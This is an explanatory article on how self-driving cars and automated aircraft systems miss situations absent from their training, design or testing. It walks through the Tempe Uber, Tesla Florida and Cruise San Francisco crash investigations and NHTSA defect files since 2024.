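# Situations missing from the training, design and testing of self-driving cars and aircraft systems, and the accidents that follow

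## How a driving or flying system comes to miss a situation

Self-driving cars and automated aircraft systems turn sensor readings into steering, braking or changes of pitch with little or no moment-to-moment help from a person. Engineers build them from rules that programmers write and models that a computer fits to recorded examples. Both can leave situations out, because programmers write rules for the situations they think of and a model has only the examples that somebody recorded. When a system in service encounters a missing situation, such as a pedestrian far from any crosswalk, a freeway lane that a road crew has closed for the night, or a faulty sensor that gives a false angle between the wing and the oncoming air, it may continue as if nothing were unusual. Some well-known accidents in both industries fit this pattern, though it is much easier to notice that a situation was missing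 than to establish that its absence caused the crash.

Automation in cars comes in two forms. An automated driving system does all the driving within stated conditions and needs no human to watch. Waymo's robotaxis use such a system and have covered more than 200 million miles, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Driver assistance, such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), steers and brakes while a human watches and is ready to take over. The human may notice the system's failure in time to correct it, so a crash investigation has to consider both the system's failure and the human's.

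### From sensor to steering wheel

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the chain of programs that makes up a classical driving system. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) deliver raw readings, and a localisation program works out where the car is, often using a detailed stored map. *Perception* turns the readings into a list of objects with positions and speeds, which should include, for example, a woman stepping off a kerb 40 metres ahead. *Prediction* forecasts where each object will be over the next several seconds. *Planning* picks a path and speed that keep clear of those positions, and a control program converts the path into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes.

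An error in one stage affects the later ones. If perception labels the woman as a signpost, prediction forecasts that she will stay where she is, and the planner, which is working correctly but from a wrong list of objects, keeps the car moving.

A system can also miss a situation that its sensors have detected. In March 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, then General Motors' self-driving company, ran into the back of an articulated bus. According to Cruise's explanation, reported in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, a model estimated where the rear of the bus would be from the dimensions of a normal bus and rejected lidar data that had detected the bus correctly. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes the same kind of failure as a tracking system that followed the front half of the bus and ignored the back half. Articulated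 buses may have been scarce in Cruise's training data, or its engineers may never have provided for a vehicle that bends, but neither account establishes which.

The first part of the chain should provide what human-factors researchers call *situational awareness*, which means perceiving what is around the vehicle, understanding what it means and anticipating what happens next. (For language models, the phrase means a model's information about itself and its own circumstances.) Perception and prediction programs correspond fairly well to perceiving and anticipating, but it is harder to say which program does the understanding. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman gives the example of a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole stands in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross and then go. If the person is a construction worker holding the pole,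 the car should stay put until the worker flips the sign to "slow". Any decent training set contains pedestrians, poles and stop signs, but an accurate list of those objects would not distinguish the two scenes.

### Written rules and learned models

In early systems, a programmer chose the format in which the software stored each object. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* gives the example of a vehicle record with fields for type, speed and whether a turn signal is on. Later stages could not use anything the programmer had left out of the record. Perception switched to machine learning early because nobody can write workable rules for finding a pedestrian in a grid of pixels. Engineers instead run thousands of labelled images through a neural network and adjust its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. Planning continued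 to use hand-written rules for longer.

A pure *end-to-end* model replaces the whole chain with one network that takes in sensor data and puts out steering and acceleration. It first learns by imitation. Training compares its output with what a human driver did in the same recorded moment and uses the error to adjust every part of the network. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, Tesla switched to this approach in 2024 with version 12 of its software, replacing thousands of lines of hand-written code with a single network. They are enthusiastic about the approach but concede that an imitating model can struggle with rare cases because the relevant examples are "sparse or absent in the dataset". Human drivers also respond inconsistently to odd situations, so even the few recordings that exist may show conflicting responses. After imitation training, developers use reinforcement learning, which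 rewards safe outcomes in rare scenes taken from the fleet or built in a simulator. How much this improves driving on real roads depends on how faithful the simulator is and what the reward measures.

The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls the term "end-to-end" overloaded. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov, quoted in Understanding AI, treats it as a way of training that can be used with separate modules. Waymo's own system is an example. The company's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes error signals that run through the whole model in training, alongside explicit objects and road elements that engineers can inspect. A separate layer checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo describes that layer as AI-based too, so it could presumably have gaps of its own. NVIDIA says that the Mercedes-Benz CLA pairs an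 end-to-end system with a parallel "classical safety stack".

If a system produces an explicit list of objects, an engineer investigating a missed situation can check whether the woman at the kerb was on it. A single network may produce no such list, leaving the engineer with only the wrong steering command to examine.

Aviation is far behind in adopting machine learning, mostly on purpose. The flight controls of airliners in service run mostly on hand-written software, and learned vision systems are only now being introduced. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the standards for approving aircraft software assume engineers have specified each behaviour explicitly and can verify it with repeatable tests. Neural networks fit these assumptions badly. Engineers normally check whether their tests have exercised all of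 the code, but every neuron in a network is active to some degree on every input, so a single test case can score 100%.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) will therefore at first accept learned components only outside the two most demanding assurance levels, which apply to functions whose failure could be catastrophic or nearly so. An early American project was similarly modest, using a small network from Collins Aerospace that suggests cruising altitudes and leaves the choice to the pilot. In a statement in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA adds that its proposed framework prevents continuous learning in safety-related systems, so a model will keep any gaps it has at approval until someone replaces it. In September 2026, EASA (2026) still described AI assistance to aircrew as under exploration. Airbus has shown a camera-based landing aid that analyses runway features.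 SAE International's *How Airbus is Developing Artificial Intelligence for Future Cockpits* (2026) describes the aid as research, and Airbus' *Computer vision, automated landing and embedded AI for tomorrow's cockpits* (2026) traces it to a series of demonstrators.

Control software without a learned model has no training data, so anyone studying an accident in which it failed in an unforeseen situation should look at its design and tests.

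### Three places to leave a situation out

A *coverage gap* is a situation that a system will encounter in use but that its training data, design assumptions or tests left out. Each kind of gap below has an invented example.

A *data gap* occurs when a situation is missing or rare in the training examples. For example, a company might record all its footage of pedestrians in a dry city, so its detector does poorly on people under umbrellas.

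A *design gap* is a situation that the engineers did not consider. A delivery drone flies back to its point of take-off when the battery runs low, and nobody on the team thought of a take-off from a moving boat. (The real case most people cite is the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, where an Uber test car's software made no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.)

A *test gap* is a situation that nobody tested before release. For example, a car's software may have a rule for railway crossings, but if the test routes never cross a railway, nobody finds out that the rule triggers too late.

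A test gap does not create a defect, but it can explain why one reached the road. If the team had tested the railway rule, they would have learned that it was late, but the test alone would not have fixed it. The defect itself might come from a data gap, a design gap or an ordinary bug.

The car industry's terms for this come from ISO 21448, a standard on hazards in systems that work as built but are still dangerous. Koopman and Widen describe its two categories. *Insufficiency of specification* means incomplete requirements, which is close to a design gap. *Performance insufficiency* means a limit of technical capability, which is broader than a data gap because it includes limited sensor range and objects hidden behind other objects. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, list incomplete datasets among the possible causes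 of performance insufficiency.

The standard also sorts scenarios by whether developers know of them and whether they are hazardous. Developers cannot plan tests for hazardous scenarios they have not thought of, so they have to drive, simulate and search, hoping to find them. Koopman and Widen point out that this approach assumes developers can reach a complete enough specification before deployment, which is a strong assumption for public roads.

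### Conditions, tails and shifts

Developers limit the problem by stating an *operational design domain* (ODD), which the standard defines as the "specific conditions under which the system is designed to function", such as certain roads, weather, light and speeds. In older systems, a human keeps the system within its ODD, as when a pilot avoids extreme weather. A car with no driver must itself refuse to start a trip outside its ODD. It must also respond safely when a sudden change in conditions puts it outside the ODD mid-trip, which is harder. An ODD describes the conditions developers intend the system to handle, and the training data may not cover them all. For example, a car's ODD may include city streets by day and night even though its training data contains hardly any night driving.

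Any realistic ODD contains a *long tail* of many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common enough to matter. Koopman compares collecting driving data to studying a lottery by buying a million tickets. The sample will almost certainly contain no grand prize, which is the outcome that matters most. Driving data can miss severe crashes in the same way. Much of the tail consists of ordinary things in an unusual combination, like the worker with the stop sign, and the number of combinations has no practical limit.

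*Distribution shift* is a difference between the mix of situations a model was trained on and the mix it encounters in use. IEEE Spectrum gives the example of a fleet that moves from a city with one kind of bus to a city with other kinds. An *out-of-distribution input* is a single input unlike anything in the training data. Koopman gives the example of a model trained on dry roads and wet roads. A frozen road is far from both groups of examples, so the model has no basis for a response. A road that is still damp after rain is between the two groups, and the model may arbitrarily treat it as fully dry or fully wet. The output may carry no warning in either case, because learned models tend to be over-confident on unfamiliar inputs.

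Distribution shift can do damage even when none of the inputs are unfamiliar. If a model handles a familiar but uncommon situation poorly, it will make more errors when that situation becomes common.

### A car trained on empty daytime roads

Suppose a company collects its data on quiet roads in the daytime, with few people about and almost none after dark, and draws its test images from nearly the same pool. All the numbers in this example are invented. The finished detector misses 0.5% of pedestrians by day and 20% by night. Night frames make up 2% of the test set, and for simplicity each frame contains one pedestrian. The average miss rate on the test is

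0.98 × 0.5% + 0.02 × 20% = 0.49% + 0.40% = **0.89%**

Customers then buy the car and drive it home from work in winter. Now 40% of its encounters with pedestrians happen at night:

0.60 × 0.5% + 0.40 × 20% = 0.30% + 8.00% = **8.3%**

The miss rate in use is more than nine times the miss rate in testing, although the detector is the same. The gap equals the increase in the share of night conditions multiplied by the difference in miss rate between night and day, or 0.38 × 19.5 points, which is about 7.4 points. If either factor were zero, the two miss rates would be equal.

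A test set has 10,000 frames, 200 of them taken at night. The detector fails on 40 of the night frames (20%) and 49 of the 9,800 day frames (0.5%). A manager who sees only the total, 89 misses in 10,000, has no reason to worry. Splitting the results by light would reveal the high failure rate at night, but someone has to think of doing it. If the test set had no night frames, the failure rate would be 0.5%, and no way of splitting the results would reveal the problem.

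The average also misleads engineers about which miss rate to reduce. Suppose they can halve only one of the two. Halving the daytime rate lowers the test score to about 0.65%, while halving the night rate lowers it only to 0.69%, so the daytime fix looks slightly better. But in use, the overall miss rate is 8.15% with the daytime fix and 4.3% with the night fix.

The detector may miss 20% of pedestrians at night because it was trained on too few night images, or because cameras gather less light after dark. More training images can't restore detail that the camera never captured. To find out which cause matters more, the company could add night images, retrain the detector and measure again. If the night failure rate drops to 3%, the shortage of images was most of the cause, but if it only drops to 18%, the company probably needs a different sensor.

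### What would show that the gap was the cause

That retraining experiment sets the standard of evidence, because the claim is that the system would have coped if the situation had been covered. Koopman applies a looser standard. He holds that, equipment defects aside, a self-driving car that makes a mistake has "by definition" met something it was under-trained on. He admits that some would object, and they have a point, because if every error counts as a gap by definition, no crash can be evidence that gaps cause errors. His view is still a sensible working attitude for a safety team.

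Accident investigators have the closest view of a real event. They can use the logs to reconstruct what the software registered second by second, and the design documents to show that a written rule left a case out. They can seldom show that the training data left a case out, because developers rarely publish that data, so they have to infer the gap from the system's behaviour. Koopman's team made this kind of inference when it found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, and concluded that the system had "apparently" had no training in rain or in construction zones. That explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. Investigators also can't tell from a single investigation how often the same thing happens elsewhere.

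Defect files and recalls show repeated failures, and sometimes contain the manufacturer's own account of what the software lacked. They tend to give little detail about how the failures happened, and manufacturers write them with their legal position in mind.

Engineers can run the same car at the same dummy on a test track by day and by night, so any difference in outcome must come from the light. The result would not show whether the cause was a shortage of night images in the training data or a weak camera. Crash statistics cover real traffic, and far more driving than any track test, but roads at night have more tired and drunk people. Comparing day with night also requires an accurate estimate of how many miles the cars drove in the dark.

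Auditors of public datasets can count exactly what is missing, but they cannot tell whether a commercial car has the same gap or whether the gap would lead to a failure. Similarly, researchers can use statistical theory to estimate how much a given amount of driving is likely to have missed, but not to identify the missing situations.

Experiments on learned models let researchers remove a situation from the training data, put it back, and measure how the error changes. To get that control, they work mostly with public data and with models that are not used in cars on the road. Trials of remedies apply the same logic to systems closer to those used on the road, and even a failed remedy is informative. Koopman notes that training on a known edge case does not always fix it. When it doesn't, either the retraining was poor or the shortage of examples was only part of the problem.

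## Investigations of fatal and serious car crashes

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent US agency that investigates aviation accidents and major accidents on roads and railways. It names each accident's probable cause and contributing factors, without assigning blame. Manufacturers give it records that outsiders rarely see. Its account of the crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, is unusually detailed because Uber gave it a log of what the software detected and predicted in the last seconds before impact.

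### Tempe, 18 March 2018

At 9:58 p.m. a Volvo XC90 was travelling north on Mill Avenue at about 45 mph, the speed limit. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted it with a self-driving system that was still in development, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if the system failed. The road was dry and the street lights were on. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road from the median, more than 100 metres from the nearest crosswalk.

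Much of what happened next resulted from how the software predicted movement. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software sorted every detected object into one of four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It usually assigned the object a goal based on its class. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane would normally get the goal of continuing along that lane. The software then predicted the object's path from this goal and the object's earlier positions, known as its *tracking history*.

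The software assigned no goal to an object in the "other" class and treated it as stationary. It also assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, but it could still project her path from her measured speed as long as it kept classifying her as a pedestrian. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded the object's tracking history and started again.

The NTSB reconstructed this sequence from the log:

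| Seconds before impact | Car's speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (from radar) | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (from lidar, as are all later rows) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
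| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. When it kept one classification long enough to build up a little history, as it had 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before the impact, it assigned her the goal of a vehicle or a bicycle and predicted that she would travel along the lane. When the classification changed, it went back to predicting that she would stay still. She was walking across the road the whole time, but neither prediction put her in front of the car until 1.5 seconds before the impact. The software then planned to steer around her to the right, but 0.3 seconds later she was too far across for that to work.

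The situation now met Uber's definition of an emergency, which was that avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s² (0.71 g) or a build-up of braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second so that it could check that the hazard was real and look for another path, or so that the operator could take over. Uber said it had added the delay because it was worried that false alarms would make the car manoeuvre violently. The operator got no alert when the delay began.

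If the hazard was still there after the one-second delay, the software would brake to its limit only if doing so would avoid the collision completely. Otherwise it would sound an alert and begin to slow gently. It was not designed to brake hard just to make an impact less severe. In Tempe the alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

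Removing the one-second delay would probably not have helped much, although the delay looks like the fatal mistake. The software limited braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³, so braking would have taken 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach full strength, and only 1.2 seconds remained before impact. A rough calculation from the logged speeds gives an impact at over 30 mph even if the software had started braking at once within those limits.

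The car could brake harder than its software allowed. Tempe police put the achievable braking at that spot at 0.92 g, enough to stop the car from 43 mph in about 21 metres, and it had about 22 metres left. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car would probably still have hit her, but at a much lower speed. There was a better opportunity to avoid the crash in the 4.4 seconds between the first detection and the emergency, when ordinary braking would have been enough.

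### What Uber left out

The NTSB wrote that Uber's "system design did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The investigators were able to examine the design, and Uber later changed it so that the system can assign a pedestrian outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road. Few public cases document a design gap this clearly.

The NTSB attributes both the wrong predicted path and the wrong classification to the software's lack of a crossing goal for the pedestrian, but the missing goal explains the path better than the classification. Without that goal, the software could easily mispredict the path of a pedestrian it had correctly identified. It is less clear why a missing goal would make the software classify a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle. The NTSB says elsewhere that the system could identify pedestrians, and that classifying objects is hard for any automated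 driving system.

The misclassification may have come from a gap in the training data, such as too few examples of people pushing bicycles across a road, from the way Uber combined its sensors, or from some rule tied to crosswalks. The NTSB described the software's rules but not the examples Uber used to train it, so a data gap at Tempe remains a guess.

Some evidence suggests that Uber did not lack data on jaywalking in general. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times with their cameras recording, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. The company's archive almost certainly contained many examples of people crossing away from crosswalks, though nobody outside Uber knows how many its engineers labelled and used for training. Uber also used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its operators to deal with jaywalkers, although it left this hazard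 out of the software they were supervising.

Jaywalking is also too common to belong to the long tail of rare situations. One day in June 2018, the city counted 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists on this stretch of Mill Avenue, along about 150 metres of road with no sidewalk, though a nearby concert probably inflated the numbers. The median had decorative brick strips that looked like a path, next to signs against crossing. The board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, called the crash "predictable and avoidable" and noted in a concurring statement that over 70% of pedestrian deaths happen between intersections, away from crosswalks.

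Uber replayed the crash in simulation with its September 2018 software, which classified the woman correctly at 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and braked in time to avoid her. This is the right kind of test of whether covering the missing situation would have prevented the crash, but Uber ran it on its own product, and the new version contained several changes at once. It had the crossing goal, kept an object's tracking history when the class changed, combined the sensors differently, and included six months of other development. The simulation can't show which of these changes would have saved her. Keeping the tracking history might have helped a great deal by itself, because her recorded positions form a line across the road.

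An ordinary production car could probably have handled the situation too. The Volvo came with automatic emergency braking that detects pedestrians, but Uber's setup switched it off whenever the self-driving system was active, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's.

Volvo later simulated its own system in 20 variations of the woman's walk, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, repeated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. These results suggest that the technology of the time could have handled the situation.

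### The operator and the company

The board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She streamed a television show on her phone for the whole trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the centre console, where the phone was. Her last downward look began about 6 seconds before the impact and lasted 5 seconds.

An attentive operator might not have noticed the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, because the car was still coming out of a curve. By 3.9 seconds before impact, the road was straight and she was in plain view. Full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped the car before it reached her. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had between 2 and 4 seconds to see her and start to respond.

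The board then listed contributing factors at Uber: inadequate procedures for assessing risk, ineffective oversight of operators, and no adequate means of dealing with *automation complacency*, the tendency of people to stop watching a system that rarely fails. It attributed all of these to an "inadequate safety culture". Uber's self-driving group had no safety division, and about five months before the crash it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. Every car had a camera pointing at the operator, but supervisors seldom looked at the video. The board then listed the pedestrian, who had a high level of methamphetamine in her blood, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

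The board included the design gap in its findings, where it faulted Uber for poorly managing the risk from limitations it should have expected, but not in the probable cause. NTSB (2019) made six recommendations in letters sent that December, none of which called for software that covers jaywalkers. The board asked Uber only to finish setting up a safety management system. This was partly because Uber had already changed the software, and partly because the board reasoned that a system in development will always have gaps, so the developer needs other safeguards to catch what the software misses.

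### Two Teslas and two crossing trucks

On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla Model S drove at 74 mph into the side of a semitrailer that was turning left across the highway. On 1 March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 crashed in much the same way at 69 mph in Delray Beach, Florida. Each car went under the trailer, which sheared off its roof and killed the driver. Both drivers were using Autopilot, a driver-assistance package that combines cruise control with automatic steering. Neither car braked or gave a collision warning.

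Both cars also had forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking. These systems were switched on in the Williston crash. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) notes that the car's data contained no record that it had identified the truck as either a moving hazard or a stationary object. Tesla said after the crash that Autopilot had failed to perceive a white trailer against a brightly lit sky.

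According to Automotive Fleet, the board found that the system "was not designed to, and could not, identify the truck crossing the Tesla's path". This is a broader limitation than difficulty with a bright sky, because a system not designed to detect crossing trucks could be expected to miss most of them. If the bright sky was the problem, the same system might have detected a dark trailer, or the same trailer on a dull day.

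After the Williston crash, NHTSA, the federal agency that regulates vehicle safety, opened a defect investigation covering 43,781 Teslas and later closed it without finding a defect. The agency noted that emergency braking systems across the industry, including Tesla's, could not be relied on up to the 2016 model year when vehicles crossed each other's paths. Manufacturers had built them to prevent rear-end collisions.

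According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, on the second crash, at Delray Beach, Tesla told investigators that it had not designed the warning and braking systems to activate for crossing traffic or to prevent crashes at high speed. The car would brake automatically only if the camera and the radar agreed that there was a target. In this crash, the camera software did not track the truck consistently, and its detections never matched the radar's.

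Tesla added that complex or unusual vehicle shapes can delay or prevent classification. This may reflect a gap in the training data, since a model trained on few trailers seen from the side might well behave this way. But low light or a weak radar return could also have caused the mismatch, and the investigators did not examine the training data.

The Tesla owner's manual gave Autopilot's operational design domain (ODD) as limited-access highways with clear lane markings and no cross traffic. The highway at Delray Beach had 34 side roads and driveways in five miles, and the NTSB judged both crash sites to be clearly outside the ODD. The software still allowed drivers to use Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings.

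Tesla's software classed the highway in the Williston crash as a "preferred roadway", where the driver could set a speed of up to 90 mph, and imposed tighter speed limits on other kinds of road. The software used the road type to restrict the car's speed, but not to prevent its own use on roads where trucks could turn across the car's path.

Tesla's engineers had considered crossing traffic and decided that Autopilot would not handle it, which was a different mistake from Uber's. A coverage gap remained because drivers could turn the system on in places where crossing traffic was bound to appear, and Tesla almost certainly knew this after the Williston crash. In 2017 the NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other manufacturers restrict their systems to the conditions they had designed them for. It rated the other five manufacturers' responses acceptable, but Tesla did not officially respond.

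During a later investigation, Tesla told the board that ODD limits do not apply to driver assistance, "because the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". NHTSA told the board that it had no plans to check whether manufacturers built in such limits.

Tesla's argument makes sense if drivers pay attention, but evidence from its own cars suggested that some did not. On the Williston trip, the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of the 37 minutes that Autopilot was active. At Delray Beach, the car detected no hands on the wheel for the last 7.7 seconds before the crash. It did not warn the driver, because at that speed the first warning would have come after about 25 seconds. A car travelling at 69 mph covers more than 750 metres in that time.

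The board found that the probable cause of both crashes was the truck driver's failure to give way, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. It listed Autopilot's design as a contributing factor because it allowed drivers to disengage. For Delray Beach, it also listed Tesla's failure to limit the system to the conditions it was designed for, and NHTSA's failure to develop a way of checking such limits. The board's formal list of causes therefore included use outside the ODD, whereas it had not included the missing crossing goal in Uber's system. NHTSA's later defect investigations of Tesla draw on many more crashes, but the Florida cases showed early on that a written ODD does not prevent drivers from using the system outside it.

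### San Francisco, 2 October 2023

A human-driven Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres, reaching nearly 8 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering firm Exponent wrote the technical annex to its report, published in January 2024. Exponent found that the software had wrongly registered the collision as an impact on the side of the car, when the woman was in front of it. The software chose its response based on the type of collision, and after this kind of side impact it would pull over to clear the lane. That is usually sensible, because a robotaxi stopped in traffic is a hazard, but in this case the car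 should have stayed where it was.

The woman's feet and lower legs were still visible to a camera on the car's left side. The software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that there had been an impact and would not have driven on without checking. People can decide to get out and look without having seen that kind of collision before.

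This seems to be a design gap. The rule for what to do after a collision relied on the software correctly identifying what the car had hit and where, and apparently did not provide for a person under the car. In November 2023 Cruise recalled its 950 cars to change the software so that they would remain stationary after a similar crash, which also suggests that a rule was at fault. The evidence for a design gap is weaker than in the Tempe crash, though, because misjudging the impact was a perception error that could have had several causes, perhaps including too few training examples of people lying on the ground against a car.

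Of the situations in these four crashes, only Cruise's was rare. Pedestrians cross between intersections every day, and trucks turn across divided highways just as routinely. Uber's operators already knew about jaywalkers, and Tesla had mentioned cross traffic in its manual. Better methods for finding unknown situations would have been of little use to either company, because neither had decided to act on what it knew. A woman thrown from one car into the path of another is much harder to anticipate, but Cruise did not need to foresee that exact sequence. A rule that the car must not move after hitting a person until it has located that person would have covered this case and many others.

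### Was human supervision the decisive failure?

The missing situations might seem a side issue if one goes only by the NTSB's probable causes. Each of the three supervised cars had a human whose job was to catch the software's mistakes but who failed to do so. Raji and Dobbe (2024) make a similar argument about Tempe and Williston in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*. They observe that journalists wrote about the engineering failures, but that both products were effectively in public testing and everyone should have expected them to fail. In their reading, the NTSB's concern was the lack of adequate safety measures around the software.

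They overstate the role of Uber's safety culture by giving it as the official cause of the Tempe crash. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the cause and said the safety culture had led to the contributing factors. But the facts support their general reading of the reports. The operator in Tempe would probably have had time to stop if she had been watching. NHTSA's reconstruction of the Williston crash found that the trailer should have been visible to the driver for at least seven seconds. At Delray Beach, according to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to try to avoid it.

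At Tempe, an attentive operator would probably have prevented the death, and so, if Uber's simulation is right, would software that covered jaywalkers. Both failures were necessary for the death, so calling one of them decisive is a judgement about which was easier or more reasonable to fix. On the night, putting the phone away was easier than rewriting the prediction software. For a company with a fleet of cars and hundreds of operators, the answer is less clear. Uber already had a rule against phones, and although it seldom checked, it caught 18 operators breaking the rule between April 2017 and February 2018.

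The two failures, software error and human inattention, are also connected, so multiplying their small individual probabilities would underestimate the chance of both happening together. The NTSB cites decades of research showing that people are very poor at monitoring automation, and that they get worse at it as the automation gets more reliable. The operator in Tempe had completed the same loop 73 times in autonomous mode. When a coverage gap matters only occasionally, the system works well most of the time, and an operator comes to believe that she can safely look away. Uber made this worse by relying on her to step in during the last second without designing the system to alert her when that second began.

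Crash investigations can't show how well supervision works, because investigators see only the cases where it failed. When an operator brakes for a jaywalker the software has missed, there is no crash to investigate. Uber's operators routinely met jaywalkers, yet none of the 37 crashes and incidents involving its cars in autonomous mode between September 2016 and the Tempe crash involved hitting a pedestrian. Perhaps the operators were stepping in, or perhaps the software projected people's paths well enough when it classified them correctly. On either explanation, the software's failure to assign jaywalkers the goal of crossing the road did not cause a crash by itself. The Tempe crash also required the unstable classification, the discarded tracking history, the limits on braking and a distracted operator.

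The Cruise crash is the only one of these cases in which an inattentive driver can't be blamed, because the robotaxi had no driver. By design, nobody could have stopped it in the few seconds it took to pull over. As companies remove human drivers, the software's fallback has to handle any situation left out of training, design and testing, and Cruise's fallback was to pull over.

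## Defect files and recalls since 2024

NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation looks for failures that recur across a fleet. It collects reports of similar incidents, questions the manufacturer and judges whether the pattern amounts to a safety defect. Since 2024 it has examined Teslas that crashed in glare, fog and dust, and Waymo robotaxis that drove past stopped school buses. Waymo has also issued recalls over how its cars respond to floodwater, closed freeway lanes and police officers' hand signals.

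### What a defect file contains

An investigation usually begins with a *preliminary evaluation*, in which the office asks the manufacturer for records and searches for similar incidents. If its concerns remain, it begins an *engineering analysis*, a longer study of how the system performs. Neither step is a finding that the vehicles are defective. NHTSA can order a recall at the end, but manufacturers nearly always file one themselves first. If incidents continue after a recall, the office can open a *recall query* to check whether the remedy worked.

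Recalls of self-driving software seldom require a trip to a garage. Waymo owns its robotaxis and had updated all of them weeks before it filed its school-bus recall. The vehicle count in such a recall includes every vehicle running the software, though most may never have malfunctioned.

Waymo left the "description of the cause" field blank in three recall reports filed with NHTSA: *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), on school buses; *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), on flooded roads; and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), on freeway construction zones. In other fields, Waymo described what the cars did wrong and what the update changes, and for the school buses it explained the mechanism well, but it wrote nothing about training data. The filings can therefore be evidence of a design gap, and sometimes of a testing gap, but they are at most weak evidence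 of a gap in the training data.

### Teslas and parked emergency vehicles

In August 2021 NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Autopilot after 11 crashes at scenes where emergency vehicles had stopped for an earlier incident. Most of the crashes happened after dark, and emergency crews had marked the scenes with flashing lights, flares, cones or an illuminated arrow board.

NHTSA's investigation concentrated on whether Autopilot kept drivers attentive, even though a fire engine parked across a lane at night, surrounded by flares, seems like a typical gap in training data. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, though it disagreed with the agency's analysis. The remedy made alerts more prominent and added checks on drivers' attention, but was not meant to improve the detection of parked vehicles. NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 and immediately opened a recall query,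 partly because cars with the update had continued to crash.

The file is good evidence that Autopilot's supervision was weak, as the NTSB had already found in Florida, but it does not explain why the software failed to respond to the parked vehicles.

### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE24031 into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) on 17 October 2024. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in which a Tesla using FSD had entered an area where conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another reportedly injured someone.

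On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. By then it had found nine crashes, still with one person killed and one injured. The case now covered about 3.2 million cars, up from 2.4 million.

The allegation had also become more specific. In 2024 NHTSA was asking generally whether FSD reacted properly to poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the first stage, identified a component that seemed to be failing, the *degradation detection system*. FSD relies on cameras alone, and Tesla added this system when it began phasing out radar in mid-2021. It is supposed to detect when the cameras can no longer see well enough and warn the driver. This is a kind of *runtime monitor*, a component that checks during operation whether the system is still in conditions it can handle.

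In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the monitor failed to detect the poor visibility or warned the supervising driver only just before impact. The agency found further crashes of this kind in Tesla's responses, and in each of those FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

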